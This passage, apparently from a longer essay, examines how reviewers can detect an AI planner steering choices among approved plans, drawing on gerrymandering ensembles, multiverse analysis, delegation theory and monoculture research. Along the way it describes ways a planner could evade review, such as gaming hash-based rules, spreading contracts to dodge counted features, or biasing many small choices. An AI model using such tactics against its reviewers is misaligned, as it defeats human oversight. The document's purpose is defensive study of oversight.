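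They also found a better way to measure how strong a tendency is. They took two matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raised its price until the model bought it only half the time. Six different additions each won at least 95% of sales when prices were equal, so they looked equally powerful, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Bits of selection have the same limit, because with two equally weighted options no tendency can score more than one bit, however much the chooser would give up for it.

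A reviewer can apply something close to the small-improvement test to plans. If a planner proposes the same supplier every time, the reviewer can make the alternatives gradually cheaper and see when it switches. A planner that was only breaking a tie should switch at once. If it switches only when the alternatives are 20% cheaper, it has a stronger tendency to pick that supplier, which might reflect a strong habit or a sound judgment about quality. The test can also fail because the planner overlooks the improvement. Allouah and colleagues offered models products that were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o about 25% of the time.

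### Fixed rules and lotteries

Since neither people nor AI systems can be relied on to pick evenly, the reviewer might replace the planner's discretion with a rule. Taking the first plan on the list requires no judgment, but it lets whoever orders the list decide. Choosing alphabetically lets whoever names the plans decide, and choosing the cheapest plan gives a lot of influence to whoever estimates the costs. A rule is safe only if nobody with a stake in the result controls the feature it uses, and a planner that writes the plans controls most of their features.

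More unusual rules don't help much. The reviewer could announce that the plan with the lowest cryptographic hash wins. A hash is a number computed from a text, and nobody can predict it without computing it, but the planner can compute it too. If the planner produces 1,000 trivially different wordings of its favorite plan and submits the one with the lowest hash, it has about an even chance of beating 999 other plans. The reviewer can prevent this by mixing into each hash a random number drawn after the planner has submitted its list, but that makes the rule a lottery.

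Once the list of plans and the odds are fixed, the planner's ends no longer affect which plan wins a lottery, so the draw itself is unsteered if we define steering by what the choice depends on. A lottery also gives Rescher the random selection he asked for. But somebody has to decide which plans go on the list and how likely each is to win, and this is the same decision as choosing a reference distribution.

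In the original grid example, a draw that gives all 1,000 plans the same chance produces a single-supplier grid 2% of the time. This lottery scores zero when measured against equal weights for plans, because any lottery scores zero against its own odds. Under the engineers' record, such a grid has a one-in-1,000 chance, so by that standard the lottery makes dependence on one supplier 20 times more likely. A draw weighted to match the record would have avoided the increase. If each design family should have had an equal chance, the same lottery makes dependence ten times less likely than it should be.

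Blankenstein and colleagues propose a lottery of this kind to correct biased tool selection. They filter the list down to the tools that can do the job, then draw one with equal probability. They report that this greatly reduces bias while still getting the tasks done. Their definition of bias almost guarantees a reduction, because they call a model unbiased when it uses each suitable tool equally often. The draw is also among tools rather than providers, so a provider that registered its weather service under five names would get five chances.

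Tossing a fair coin between two plans seems to avoid the question of what odds to give each. Someone still has to decide which plan gets heads, and they may have no reason for that choice, but it doesn't change either plan's chances. If the odds are unequal, deciding which plan gets the larger chance is most of the decision. And a fair coin is obviously appropriate only if there are really two options, which again depends on what counts as one plan.

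The reviewer can at least check the odds before the draw. For example, an equal draw among the 60 tied plans would have a 20% chance of leaving the region dependent on one supplier. A reviewer who finds that chance too high has discovered a preference about suppliers, which means the plans were not tied.

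## Reference distributions in electoral maps and data analysis

Setting the odds of a lottery means building a reference distribution, and people have tried to build one for important choices in electoral districting and data analysis. Many maps of an American state's electoral districts would satisfy the law, and whoever draws the districts picks one. Scientists usually report one analysis of a dataset, even though many methods are defensible. In both fields, outsiders have wanted to know whether someone chose the map or method to get a particular result.

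### How to build an ensemble of maps

Partisan gerrymandering is drawing districts to favor a party, which can change who wins an election even if every vote stays the same. To weaken a party, mapmakers pack many of its supporters into a few districts, which it wins by huge margins, and split up, or crack, the rest across districts where they fall short. A lopsided result doesn't prove gerrymandering, because a party whose voters cluster in cities may lose seats under ordinary maps too.

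Researchers separate these explanations by generating an ensemble, a large collection of alternative maps. They start from small voting areas called precincts and write the legal criteria into a program. The strict criteria require every district to be connected and all districts to have nearly equal populations. Others, such as compact shapes and few split counties, are matters of degree, so each gets a weight. The program uses no data about parties.

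The program then takes a random walk through the possible maps. A typical step merges two neighboring districts and divides them again along a new random border. Suppose each additional split county halves a map's weight, and the new border would split three more counties. The program then accepts the change one time in eight and otherwise keeps the old map. As long as it proposes each change as often as its reverse, a map with three more split counties turns up one-eighth as often in the long run. After enough steps, the starting map no longer affects which maps turn up, and the program saves a map every so often until it has thousands.

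For each saved map, researchers add up the votes from past elections, precinct by precinct, and count the seats each party would have won. They then rank the maps by that count and see where the enacted map falls. If only 2% of the ensemble gives a party as few seats as the enacted map does, the enacted map scores 5.6 bits of selection against that party.

Gerrymanderers can use similar software to generate thousands of legal maps and enact the one that suits them best. This is best-of-n selection with the legal criteria as the review.

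### The evidence in *Rucho v. Common Cause*

The U.S. Supreme Court considered evidence of this kind in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), which concerned a Republican map from North Carolina and a Democratic one from Maryland. North Carolina's redistricting committee had listed partisan advantage among its official criteria, and its chair wanted the map to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats regardless of the statewide vote.

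One expert generated 3,000 maps that followed the committee's criteria except partisan advantage. All of them would have elected at least one more Democrat than the enacted map, and 77% would have elected three or four more. A second expert generated 24,518 maps using more generic criteria, such as compactness. Over 99% of these would have elected at least one more Democrat than the enacted map, and over 70% would have elected two or three more.

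If the 3,000 maps were independent draws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one map in 1,000 would limit Democrats to three seats. That implies at least ten bits of selection, while the second ensemble supports only about 6.6. The enacted map is extreme under both baselines, even though they differ, as the baselines for the grid did. We can therefore conclude that something else shaped the map without deciding which list of criteria is right.

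The Maryland plaintiffs could compare the new map with the smallest change the law required, so they didn't need an ensemble. After the census, the state had to remove about 10,000 of the more than 700,000 people in its Sixth District. Democratic officials moved 360,000 residents out and 350,000 in. Republicans fell from 47% of the district's registered voters to 33%, Democrats rose from 36% to 44%, and Democrats won the next four elections there. A reviewer could also use the smallest required change as a baseline when a planner revises an existing plan, but not when it starts from nothing.

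### Why the justices disagreed about the baseline

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority in *Rucho*, held that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Courts would need a clear, manageable and politically neutral standard, and the majority found none because fairness in districting can mean several incompatible things.

Fairness in an electoral map might mean more competitive districts, but if every district were close, a party with a narrow statewide lead could win nearly all of them. It might mean seats in proportion to votes, but the Constitution doesn't require that, and mapmakers might achieve it only by packing and cracking voters on purpose. Or it might mean following traditional criteria, but protecting incumbents also protects the existing balance between the parties, and compact districts can pack a party's voters together if they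 live in cities.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, replied that courts could avoid defining fairness by asking what map the state would have drawn, given its geography and its own criteria, if partisan gain had played no part. Kagan compared Maryland with Massachusetts, where Republicans also get about 35% of the statewide vote. Massachusetts Republicans are spread so evenly that ordinary criteria consistently produce an all-Democratic delegation. Maryland Republicans cluster in two areas, so ordinary criteria leave them better off. Kagan's baseline would therefore treat the two states differently, although a proportional standard would treat them alike.

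Kagan's baseline resembles comparing a planner with the same planner without its own ends, since it removes the suspect aim and keeps everything else. The majority objected that the criteria come from the people under suspicion. Different criteria would move the median map, so the same map could be lawful or unlawful depending on what its makers said they were trying to do. The majority also saw no principled way to decide whether a map could be 20%, 40%, or 60% away from the median and still be acceptable.

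Kagan thought it was an advantage that criteria varied between states, because using each state's own criteria kept judges' preferences out of the baseline. She also thought that a map more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives was too skewed wherever the limit was set. In addition to evidence that the map was an outlier, the lower courts had required proof that the mapmakers' main purpose was to entrench a party, and they had given the state a chance to offer another explanation.

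The objection about who writes the criteria applies to AI planners. A planner that helps write the criteria can favor ones that its preferred plan meets, so the reviewer should write them, preferably before any plan exists. Kagan's answer about where to draw the line is convincing for extreme cases but helps little with a map more skewed than 85% of the alternatives.

The majority had another reason that applies less to planners. It held that mapmakers may lawfully seek some partisan advantage, so proving that they sought it wouldn't show that they broke the law. A reviewer can avoid this problem by forbidding the planner to pursue any goals of its own.

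### How the sampling method favors some maps

Two researchers who agree on the legal criteria can still get different ensembles, because their sampling methods may favor different maps. Many programs draw a new border between districts by merging them, linking all their precincts into a random tree (a network with no loops), and then cutting one link. These methods tend to favor districts whose precincts can be linked into a tree in many ways.

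Suppose a state has 16 precincts in a four-by-four grid and must be divided into four districts of four precincts each. A square district has four possible trees, because its precincts form a loop and removing any one of the four links leaves a tree. A district that is a single row has only one. If a program weights each map by the number of ways to choose a tree in every district, a map of four squares gets 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 times the weight of a map of four rows, a difference of eight bits, even though both maps may be legal.

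A sampler's tendency to favor compact districts may be welcome where the law calls for compactness, but the law rarely specifies how strong that preference should be. Giving every legal map the same weight, as the principle of indifference suggests, would be worse in practice, because most ways of dividing a large state into connected districts have long, winding borders that no legislature would adopt. Researchers can reweight the maps to correct for a sampler's known tendencies, but they have to decide what distribution to aim for.

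### Baselines that ignore race

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits districting that gives members of a racial group less opportunity than other voters to elect the candidates they prefer. Judging whether they have less opportunity requires a benchmark. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama defended a map with one majority-Black district out of seven and proposed a race-neutral benchmark. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *Allen v. Milligan*, a computer would draw millions of maps using traditional criteria but not race, and the benchmark would be the average or median number of districts in those maps where a minority group formed a majority.

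The Court rejected this. It found nothing in the statute suggesting that equal access to voting depends on complicated simulations, and it said that the maps Alabama relied on didn't accurately represent the state's districting process. None of the roughly two million simulated maps had a second district of this kind, but the Court called that number "close to irrelevant" because Alabama has at least trillions of trillions of possible maps.

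The point about the number of maps is the weakest of these. Two million independent random draws would estimate how common any feature is to within a tenth of a percentage point, however many maps are possible. But more draws won't help if the sampler leaves out something that real mapmakers consider. A feature can also be very rare among random maps without being unreasonable. For example, the plaintiffs had drawn at least one map with two majority-Black districts that respected the traditional criteria.

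In a dissent from the same U.S. Supreme Court decision, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that without an undiluted benchmark, nobody can say votes have been diluted. The majority had declined to judge a "contest of computers", but Thomas thought that choosing a benchmark was at least as hard without computers. He also thought it unfair that plaintiffs could use a program to find one map they liked, while the state apparently couldn't use a program to show that the plaintiffs' map was an outlier. The majority had said in a footnote that it wasn't ruling out all such evidence.

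Three years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six justices did adopt a baseline that excludes race. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion compares a state's criteria, such as compactness, protection for incumbents or a particular party's prospects, to the parameters of a map-drawing program. Under the opinion, minority voters are entitled only to whatever chance of electing their candidates results from the state's permissible criteria.

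Plaintiffs who offer an alternative map to prove their case therefore may not use race to draw it, and the map must meet the state's other lawful goals, including partisan ones, as well as the state's own map does. Alito also said that the inference of racial motive is strong if a state's criteria produce many maps with majority-minority districts and the state can't give a legitimate reason for rejecting all of them.

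Alito argued that the Constitution almost never lets a state sort voters by race, but that federal courts can't stop it from sorting them by party. Where race and party are closely correlated, a court has to separate them, or plaintiffs could present a partisan complaint as a racial one. The majority said it wasn't overruling *Allen*, since Alabama hadn't defended its map on political grounds.

Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, imagined a circular county that is 90% Black and votes heavily Democratic, surrounded by five mostly White districts that vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and gives each to a different mostly White district. If the legislature says it wanted six safe Republican seats, no alternative map can meet that goal and keep the circle whole, so the challenge fails. Kagan argued that Congress had amended the law in 1982 to make liability depend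 on a map's effects rather than its makers' motives.

In *Rucho*, Kagan wanted a baseline that removed partisan aims, while Alito's baseline in *Callais* keeps them and removes race. If an ensemble for North Carolina contained only maps with ten Republican seats, the enacted map would look ordinary and score zero bits. This comparison is a sensible way to test whether mapmakers cared about race as well as party, but it can't show whether voters lost influence for some other reason. Kagan thought Congress had told courts to ask the second question, and simulated maps can't settle whether she was right.

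The effects soon reached other states. *Judges order review of Georgia's district maps under new voting rights rules* (Hallerman, 2026) reported in August that a federal appeals panel had told a lower court to reconsider its finding that Georgia's earlier maps illegally weakened Black voting power. Talking Points Memo's *Tennessee Gerrymandering Challenge Fails, Just as Supreme Court Intended* reported that a panel of judges unanimously refused to block a new Tennessee map drawn to give Republicans all nine seats.

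### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

A program generates an ensemble of maps, but a reference distribution can also come from people who do the same task independently. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same records of soccer players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin.

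The teams commented on one another's methods before settling on their final analyses, but their choices still differed, and they used 21 different combinations of control variables. Each team estimated the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player divided by the odds for a light-skinned one. These ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs about the answer explained much of the variation.

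One of the 29 teams had to have the highest estimate, even if they were all honest. The top estimate, 2.93, was unusual compared with the other 28, but that alone doesn't show that the team chose its method to get a dramatic result. A critic who picks out the top team after seeing the results and gives it a score of 4.9 bits, for a one-in-29 result, makes the same mistake as someone who infers a planner's goal from the plan it submitted.

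The 29 teams were also volunteers, so the spread of their answers reflects the methods that researchers who sign up for such a project tend to choose, which may differ from the full range of defensible methods.

### Running every reasonable analysis

Multiverse analysis is meant to cover that full range. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed that researchers list the reasonable options at each step and run every combination. Five decisions with three options each would give 243 analyses. They applied this to a published study of whether women's religious and political attitudes change with the menstrual cycle. That study required decisions about which days count as fertile, who counts as single and whom to exclude. Whether the results were statistically significant often depended on such decisions.

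A reader can then see where the published result falls among all the others, much as a court can with an enacted map. But somebody has to decide which options are reasonable, and each combination usually counts equally. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), warned that the spread is misleading if the analyses aren't equivalent. One analysis may use a worse measurement than another or be less precise, and two may even estimate different things. In the soccer data, for instance, a team that adjusts for position compares defenders with defenders, while a team that makes no adjustment compares all players.

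Suppose ten analyses use a good measurement and find an effect of 0.5, while 90 use a measurement so poor that they find no effect. The average is 0.05, so a researcher who reports 0.5 looks like an outlier who searched for a result, even though 0.5 is the best estimate. Anyone could discredit a finding this way by adding more bad analyses, just as a planner could pad its list with ferry timetables.

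Del Giudice and Gangestad would run all the options only where there is good reason to think them equivalent. Where one option is better, the researcher should use only that one. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, the researcher can still run them all, but should treat the spread as exploratory and not as a test of the result.

This criticism matters especially for plans, because approved plans are rarely equally good. If most of them are mediocre, a planner that finds an excellent one will look like an outlier on any feature that excellent plans tend to share. The remedy is to compare the chosen plan only with plans that meet the reviewer's criteria at least as well, much as *Callais* requires an alternative map to do just as well. For the grid, comparing a single-supplier plan with the 60 that tied for first place, instead of with all 1,000, lowers the score from 5.6 bits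 to 2.3.

### Building a baseline for an AI planner's choices

Ensembles of maps work because several conditions hold at once, and the grid meets only some of them.

| What the baseline needs | District maps | Analyses of one dataset | Plans for a regional grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria from someone other than the chooser | Often missing, since legislatures write many of their own | Partly supplied by the standards of the field | Possible if the reviewer writes them first |
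| A cheap test of whether an option is acceptable | A program can check most rules | Experts have to judge | The reviewer has to study each plan |
| A way to sample the options | Random walk over fixed precincts | Combinations of listed choices | Only plans that some person or system thinks of |
| An outcome that follows from the option | Seats, using past votes | The estimate itself | The number of suppliers, but few long-term effects |

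A reviewer could copy much of the method by publishing the criteria, recording "depends on one supplier" as an outcome of interest, and having many AI systems plan the same grid independently. If they produced 30 plans, all acceptable and none dependent on one supplier, the reviewer could be 95% confident that single-supplier plans occur less than about 10% of the time. A planner that then proposed one would score at least 3.3 bits. The reviewer would need about 3,000 plans to support a score of ten bits, as in North Carolina. AI systems might write that many cheaply, but people would have to review them all or trust a program to do it.

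The 30 plans would also have to be independent. AI systems can share defaults, as the coding agents did, so plans from 30 similar systems might be little more informative than one plan. The teams in the many-analysts study came from different places and disciplines, which gave that study an advantage in independence.

Open-ended plans are harder to sample. Every district map assigns the same precincts to districts, so a random walk can in principle reach almost any map, but nobody has a complete list of the parts that could make up a grid plan. If the planner proposes a kind of contract that no other system considered, its plan has zero probability of being sampled, and the reviewer can't tell from that whether the planner was steering or being inventive. The reviewer could require every plan to use a fixed catalogue of routes, equipment and suppliers. Sampling would then work much as it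 does for maps, but the planner would lose some of the freedom that made it useful.

Most consequences of a plan also can't be calculated from its text. Even for maps, the majority in *Rucho* doubted that past votes predict future seats. Two years after Democrats lost a challenge to Pennsylvania's map, they went from 7 of the state's 19 congressional seats to 11. The results of an electricity grid plan depend on future prices, technology and where people live, so two plans that look alike on paper may turn out very differently. A sample of plans is therefore most useful for features that can be read directly from each plan, such as who gets the contracts or which town gets power first.

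Naming those features in advance creates a risk that the planner will learn of them and work around them. Kagan expected that if courts could strike down gerrymanders, officials would stop announcing their aims. Similarly, a planner that knew the reviewer was counting suppliers could spread its contracts among five firms and pursue its ends through something the reviewer wasn't counting. The reviewer can publish the criteria for approval but seal the list of outcomes until the planner has submitted its plan.

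## When freedom to choose among approved plans is dangerous

A reviewer with a baseline can measure how unusual a planner's choice was, but can't tell from that alone how much harm the planner's freedom could do. A cap on the amplification ratio connects the two. With a cap of ten, no outcome can be more than ten times as likely as under the baseline, so the amount of protection depends on the baseline.

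### One cap, six references

The table applies a cap of ten to the grid example, using baselines from earlier sections.

| Reference | Chance of dependence under the reference | Highest chance with a cap of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' record | 0.1% | 1% |
| Each approved plan equally likely | 2% | 20% |
| Each design family equally likely | 20% | No limit |
| The reviewer's 60 tied plans equally likely | 20% | No limit |
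| An informed reviewer's favorite, if it uses several suppliers | 0% | 0% |
| Inaction | No grid gets built | The planner can't propose anything |

When design families are equally likely, each has a 20% chance under the reference. Ten times that is more than 100%, so the cap doesn't prevent the planner from always choosing a single-supplier plan. The planner would still have to vary which one it chose. If the 20 single-supplier plans share their family's probability equally, each has a 1% chance under the reference and at most a 10% chance under the cap. A planner that picked at random among ten of them would obey the cap and make dependence on a single supplier certain.

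Someone willing to accept a 5% chance of dependence on a single supplier could let the planner choose any plan up to 50 times as often as the reference does if the reference is the engineers' record, but only 2.5 times as often if the reference treats all plans as equally likely. If the reference treats families of plans as equally likely, no cap is tight enough, because even a planner that matched the reference exactly would choose a single supplier 20% of the time.

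The references also differ in how much good planning they prevent. Under equal weights, a cap of ten gives every plan at most a 1% chance, so the planner has to spread its choices over at least 100 plans even if one is clearly best. If the reference is the engineers' record, the planner can always pick the best plan as long as engineers choose it at least 10% of the time. Using an informed reviewer's favorite or inaction as the reference is safe only because the planner then has nothing to decide.

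### Unusual choices and harmful ones

Suppose that dependence on one supplier costs the region $500 million on average. A lottery that gives each design family the same chance makes dependence 20% likely, so its expected cost is $100 million, yet it scores zero bits of selection when measured against its own odds. A planner that makes dependence ten times as likely as in the engineers' record, 1% instead of 0.1%, scores 3.3 bits, but its expected cost is only $5 million. Even at 100 times the engineers' rate, the expected cost would be $50 million, half that of the lottery.

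Even a neutral choice is unsafe when the reference is harmful, and Bensinger's randomly sampled plan is the extreme case. If the reference is harmless, a large departure from it can be safe. For example, a planner that always stores the spare cable at the same depot might score ten bits without harming anyone. In such cases, a reviewer who treats every large departure as an emergency will reject good plans for very little protection.

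### Ten choices between two acceptable options

Choices that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together, as in the example of the ten quantilizers. Suppose a reviewer approves ten regional grids over several years. In each case, the control software could come from firm A or firm B, and the reviewer has no preference. If all ten contracts go to A, B closes and the country has only one supplier. If a fair coin settles each contract, the probability that A wins all ten is 1 in 1,024. A planner steering toward that outcome can guarantee it by choosing A every time, even though no single choice scores more than one bit.

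The planner doesn't have to choose A every time to make a large difference.

| Chance of choosing A each time | Chance that all ten contracts go to A | Times likelier than with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 58 |
| 90% | 35% | 357 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,024 |

A planner that chooses A 75% of the time would be hard to catch. It would typically award A seven or eight of the ten contracts, and a planner that flipped a fair coin for each contract would award A at least eight about 5% of the time.

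Each choice can also look unbiased on its own. Suppose training left the planner with a fixed preference for one firm, and either firm was equally likely to be the favorite. Before anyone has seen the planner work, each contract has a 50% chance of going to A, as with a fair coin. But all ten contracts go to the same firm, so A has a 50% chance of getting every one, which is 512 times the chance with a separate coin flip for each contract. A cap applied to each contract separately would detect no departure from a fair coin.

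If the bad outcome happens only when A wins all ten contracts, the reviewer can make it much less likely by tossing a coin for a few of them. With three contracts decided by coin, the planner can't raise the chance of the bad outcome above one in eight. This works poorly if B would close after losing any eight of the ten contracts. The planner could then award the other seven to A and would need A to win only one of the three coin tosses, which has a seven in eight chance of happening.

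### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* defines decisions as low-stakes when no handful of them matters much on its own. Instead, the system's average performance matters, over a period much longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. The AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

Christiano's formal version compares the AI with an aligned one, meaning one that tries to do what people want. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, assuming that all later decisions are aligned. Let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss within a constant multiple of

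ρ × k × √T

If each decision can cost at most $1,000, retraining takes ten decisions, and there are 10,000 decisions in all, the bound on the total cost is $1 million, or $100 per decision. With a million decisions, the bound falls to $10 per decision. Christiano can prove such a bound only for models simpler than neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

The software contracts fail this test, although each looks minor. Suppose losing firm B would cost $1 billion. If fair coins settle the later contracts, giving the first one to A instead of tossing a coin raises the chance of losing B from one in 1,024 to one in 512, at an expected cost of about $1 million. But once A has nine contracts, giving it the tenth as well costs the full $1 billion. That makes ρ $1 billion, so the bound is useless.

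Correlation alone doesn't break the low-stakes assumption. If 1,000 copies of a planner each make the same $1,000 mistake, they lose $1 million in total, which may be tolerable. The assumption breaks when the harm depends on the combination of their choices, as with the contracts, or when too many copies act before anyone can retrain them. Because k counts decisions, not days, if thousands of offices start using a planner on the same morning, k can be very large even if retraining takes only a week.

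Retraining also depends on what the feedback measures. If developers train the planner on whether the reviewer approved its plans, choosing A and choosing B earn the same reward, so retraining won't remove a preference for A. Christiano regards finding a good objective as the main difficulty in the low-stakes setting, and acknowledges that it can still be very risky if people don't understand what the AI is doing. The situation could then get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". A commenter on the post has since argued that existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. That may be true where feedback measures what people care about, but those techniques don't help with differences between plans that the reviewer can't see or hasn't thought to score.

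### Judging danger without a baseline

We can judge the danger in a single task without a reference distribution, from the gap between the informed values of the best and worst approved plans. A plan's informed value is how good the reviewer would judge it to be if they understood all its consequences. If the gap is small, any choice among the plans is safe.

If every approved grid plan would benefit the region by between $900 million and $950 million, even a planner trying to harm the region could cost it at most $50 million compared with the best approved plan. We can calculate this limit without deciding how likely each plan should have been, and it stays the same if one plan is split into ten trivial variants.

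This seems like the right test of danger for a single task, where someone can apply it. For several tasks together, we have to measure the gap between combinations of plans. Each software contract has a gap of zero if we assume the others are split between the firms, but the gap between the best and worst sets of ten contracts is $1 billion.

A large gap is also not always dangerous. If one approved plan is worth $5 billion and the rest are worth at least $900 million, a hostile planner can deprive the region of up to $4.1 billion, but the region is still better off than with no new grid. Someone worried about harm rather than missed benefits should compare the worst approved plan with doing nothing, which works well as a zero point for the plans' value even though it was a poor reference distribution for choices among them.

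### How much choice to allow

If the gap is too large, the reviewer can approve fewer plans. Economists have studied this problem, which they call delegation, since the 1970s. A principal, the person with authority, decides which actions to permit. An agent who knows more but wants something different then picks whichever permitted action it likes best. The principal can't pay the agent to choose well. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the framework to the 1978 thesis of Bengt Holmström, who found that the principal should allow more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's own.

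Suppose a region will need between 0 and 100 units of new capacity, with every amount equally likely. Only the planner knows the amount needed, and it always wants to build ten units more. The reviewer wants to minimize the average squared error. If the planner has complete freedom, it always builds ten units too many, so the average is 100. The best ceiling, 90 units, lowers the average to about 87. Fixing the capacity at 50 in advance gives 833, so letting the planner choose is much better despite its bias. If the planner instead wants 30 units too many, complete freedom gives 900, which is worse than fixing the amount, and the best ceiling falls to 70.

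Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, developed a version that is closer to plan review. The principal can check the project that the agent proposes but doesn't know what other projects the agent could have proposed. In the 2008 working version of the paper, they prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should refuse some beneficial projects. The principal loses almost nothing by refusing a barely useful project, and the agent may then propose a much better one. The principal should also demand more from a project the more the agent stands to gain from it.

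We can easily work out the size of this effect if we use the same minimum value for every plan. Suppose each plan is worth between −$100 million and +$100 million to the region, with every value equally likely, and the planner's preferences are unrelated to that value. If no plan reaches the minimum, the region builds nothing.

| Plans the planner can choose from | Best minimum value | Average benefit with that minimum | Average benefit if any plan above zero passes |
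|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million |
| 2 | $15.5 million | $38.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 10 | $57.4 million | $71.5 million | $50.0 million |
| 1,000 | $98.6 million | $99.2 million | $50.0 million |

With 1,000 plans available, the reviewer can set the minimum so high that the gap between the best and worst approved plans is at most $1.4 million, so the planner's own preferences hardly matter. Armstrong and Vickers likewise prove, under some technical conditions, that the principal should permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more of them. This is encouraging for capable planners, since a planner that can find many good plans can also meet a stricter standard.

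### What the reviewer would have to know

All of this assumes that the reviewer can recognize a plan's value once they see it, but informed value depends on consequences that a real reviewer may not understand. Setting the minimum also requires some idea of how good the available plans are. If the reviewer requires a plan worth at least $98 million and the best one is worth $90 million, nothing gets built.

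Hajiaghayi and Shin report that a principal who knows the distribution of values can set a threshold that guarantees at least half of what they would get on average by seeing every option and choosing for themselves. If the principal doesn't know the distribution and has only one agent, no rule can guarantee any fixed share. Asking several agents for proposals can help, because each wants its own proposal to win. That supports Drexler's hope for competing planners, but the benefit depends on what the agents know and how alike their options are.

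The reviewer also has to know how the planner's preferences differ from their own. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) doesn't require the principal to know anything about the circumstances the agent has observed, but it still assumes the principal knows the agent's preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for AI systems.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, drop this assumption. They consider an AI that may be perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile, and examine the best and worst results each way of using it could produce. In their example, a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. Treating a patient it helps earns one point, and treating a patient it harms loses one. The doctor gives the AI new information that also divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks which group needs treatment.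 If that information identifies the right patients, a helpful AI gets everyone in the 40% group treated, averaging 0.4 points per patient. A hostile AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment, which fits what the doctor already knows about the whole population. The doctor then treats the wrong 60%, averaging −0.6. Ignoring the AI and treating nobody scores zero.

The doctor can limit the damage by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the new information separates 1% of them from the rest, a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. But if 50% need treatment, the doctor has no firm opinion about the other 99% either, and a hostile AI can sway the decision for them instead. The same limit would work for a reviewer who lets a new planner design one region's grid, as long as the reviewer has a settled plan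 for the other regions.

### The case for keeping a baseline

For open-ended plans, nobody knows the gap. Finding it means finding the worst approved plan, which requires searching the whole approved set and understanding every plan in it. Sampling doesn't solve this. If a reviewer studies 100 randomly chosen plans at length and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of plans are bad, but a hostile planner would look for any bad plan that remains. The percentage also depends on how the reviewer drew the sample, so sampling still relies on a reference distribution.

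A reviewer can sometimes limit the gap without measuring it, for example by approving only plans that cost at most $2 billion and that the region could reverse within two years. Such limits are plausible for a grid built from familiar equipment. They are much less convincing for whole-brain emulation, because people may be unable to undo the result and a plan restricted to familiar steps probably wouldn't work.

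Investigators also can't tell from the gap whether the planner steered. If a region's only supplier fails, they can infer from a large gap that the planner could have chosen better, but not whether it chose that supplier to serve its own ends, out of habit or by mistake. To find out, they would have to compare the choice with what another planner would have done, or with what the same planner does when someone changes the supplier's owner. A losing bidder may have a fair complaint even when the gap is zero, because two plans that are equally good for the region can be worth very different amounts to the bidding firms.

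A reviewer should therefore start with the gap when deciding whether to let a planner choose at all, but needs a baseline to decide whether to trust the planner with the next task.

### One habit in many places

The software contracts could all go to firm A without anybody wanting firm B to close, if every region used the same planner and it slightly favored A. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop.

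Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared system is better than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the list. A separate ranking would often serve it better, because it might not repeat a mistake in the first one. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

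The loss when AI systems make the same choice may be modest. In an example from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), two firms' AI systems screen applicants by reading either their CVs or their letters, which are equally informative. Of the people hired, 73% are highly productive if the systems read different kinds of document and 69% if both read the same kind. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave.

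*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that a single employer's arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, but that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when many employers use the same system and it shuts the same person out everywhere. In the paper's example, two hiring systems are equally accurate, but one wrongly rejects Juan and the other wrongly rejects Alice. If ten employers all use the first system, all ten reject Juan. Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random among several equally good systems for each decision. If each employer tossed a coin between these two, the chance of all ten rejecting Juan would be 1 in 1,024, the same as for the software contracts.

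Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. If two firms choose from three candidates using random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture wastes information, though a single system that combined many different algorithms might avoid this.

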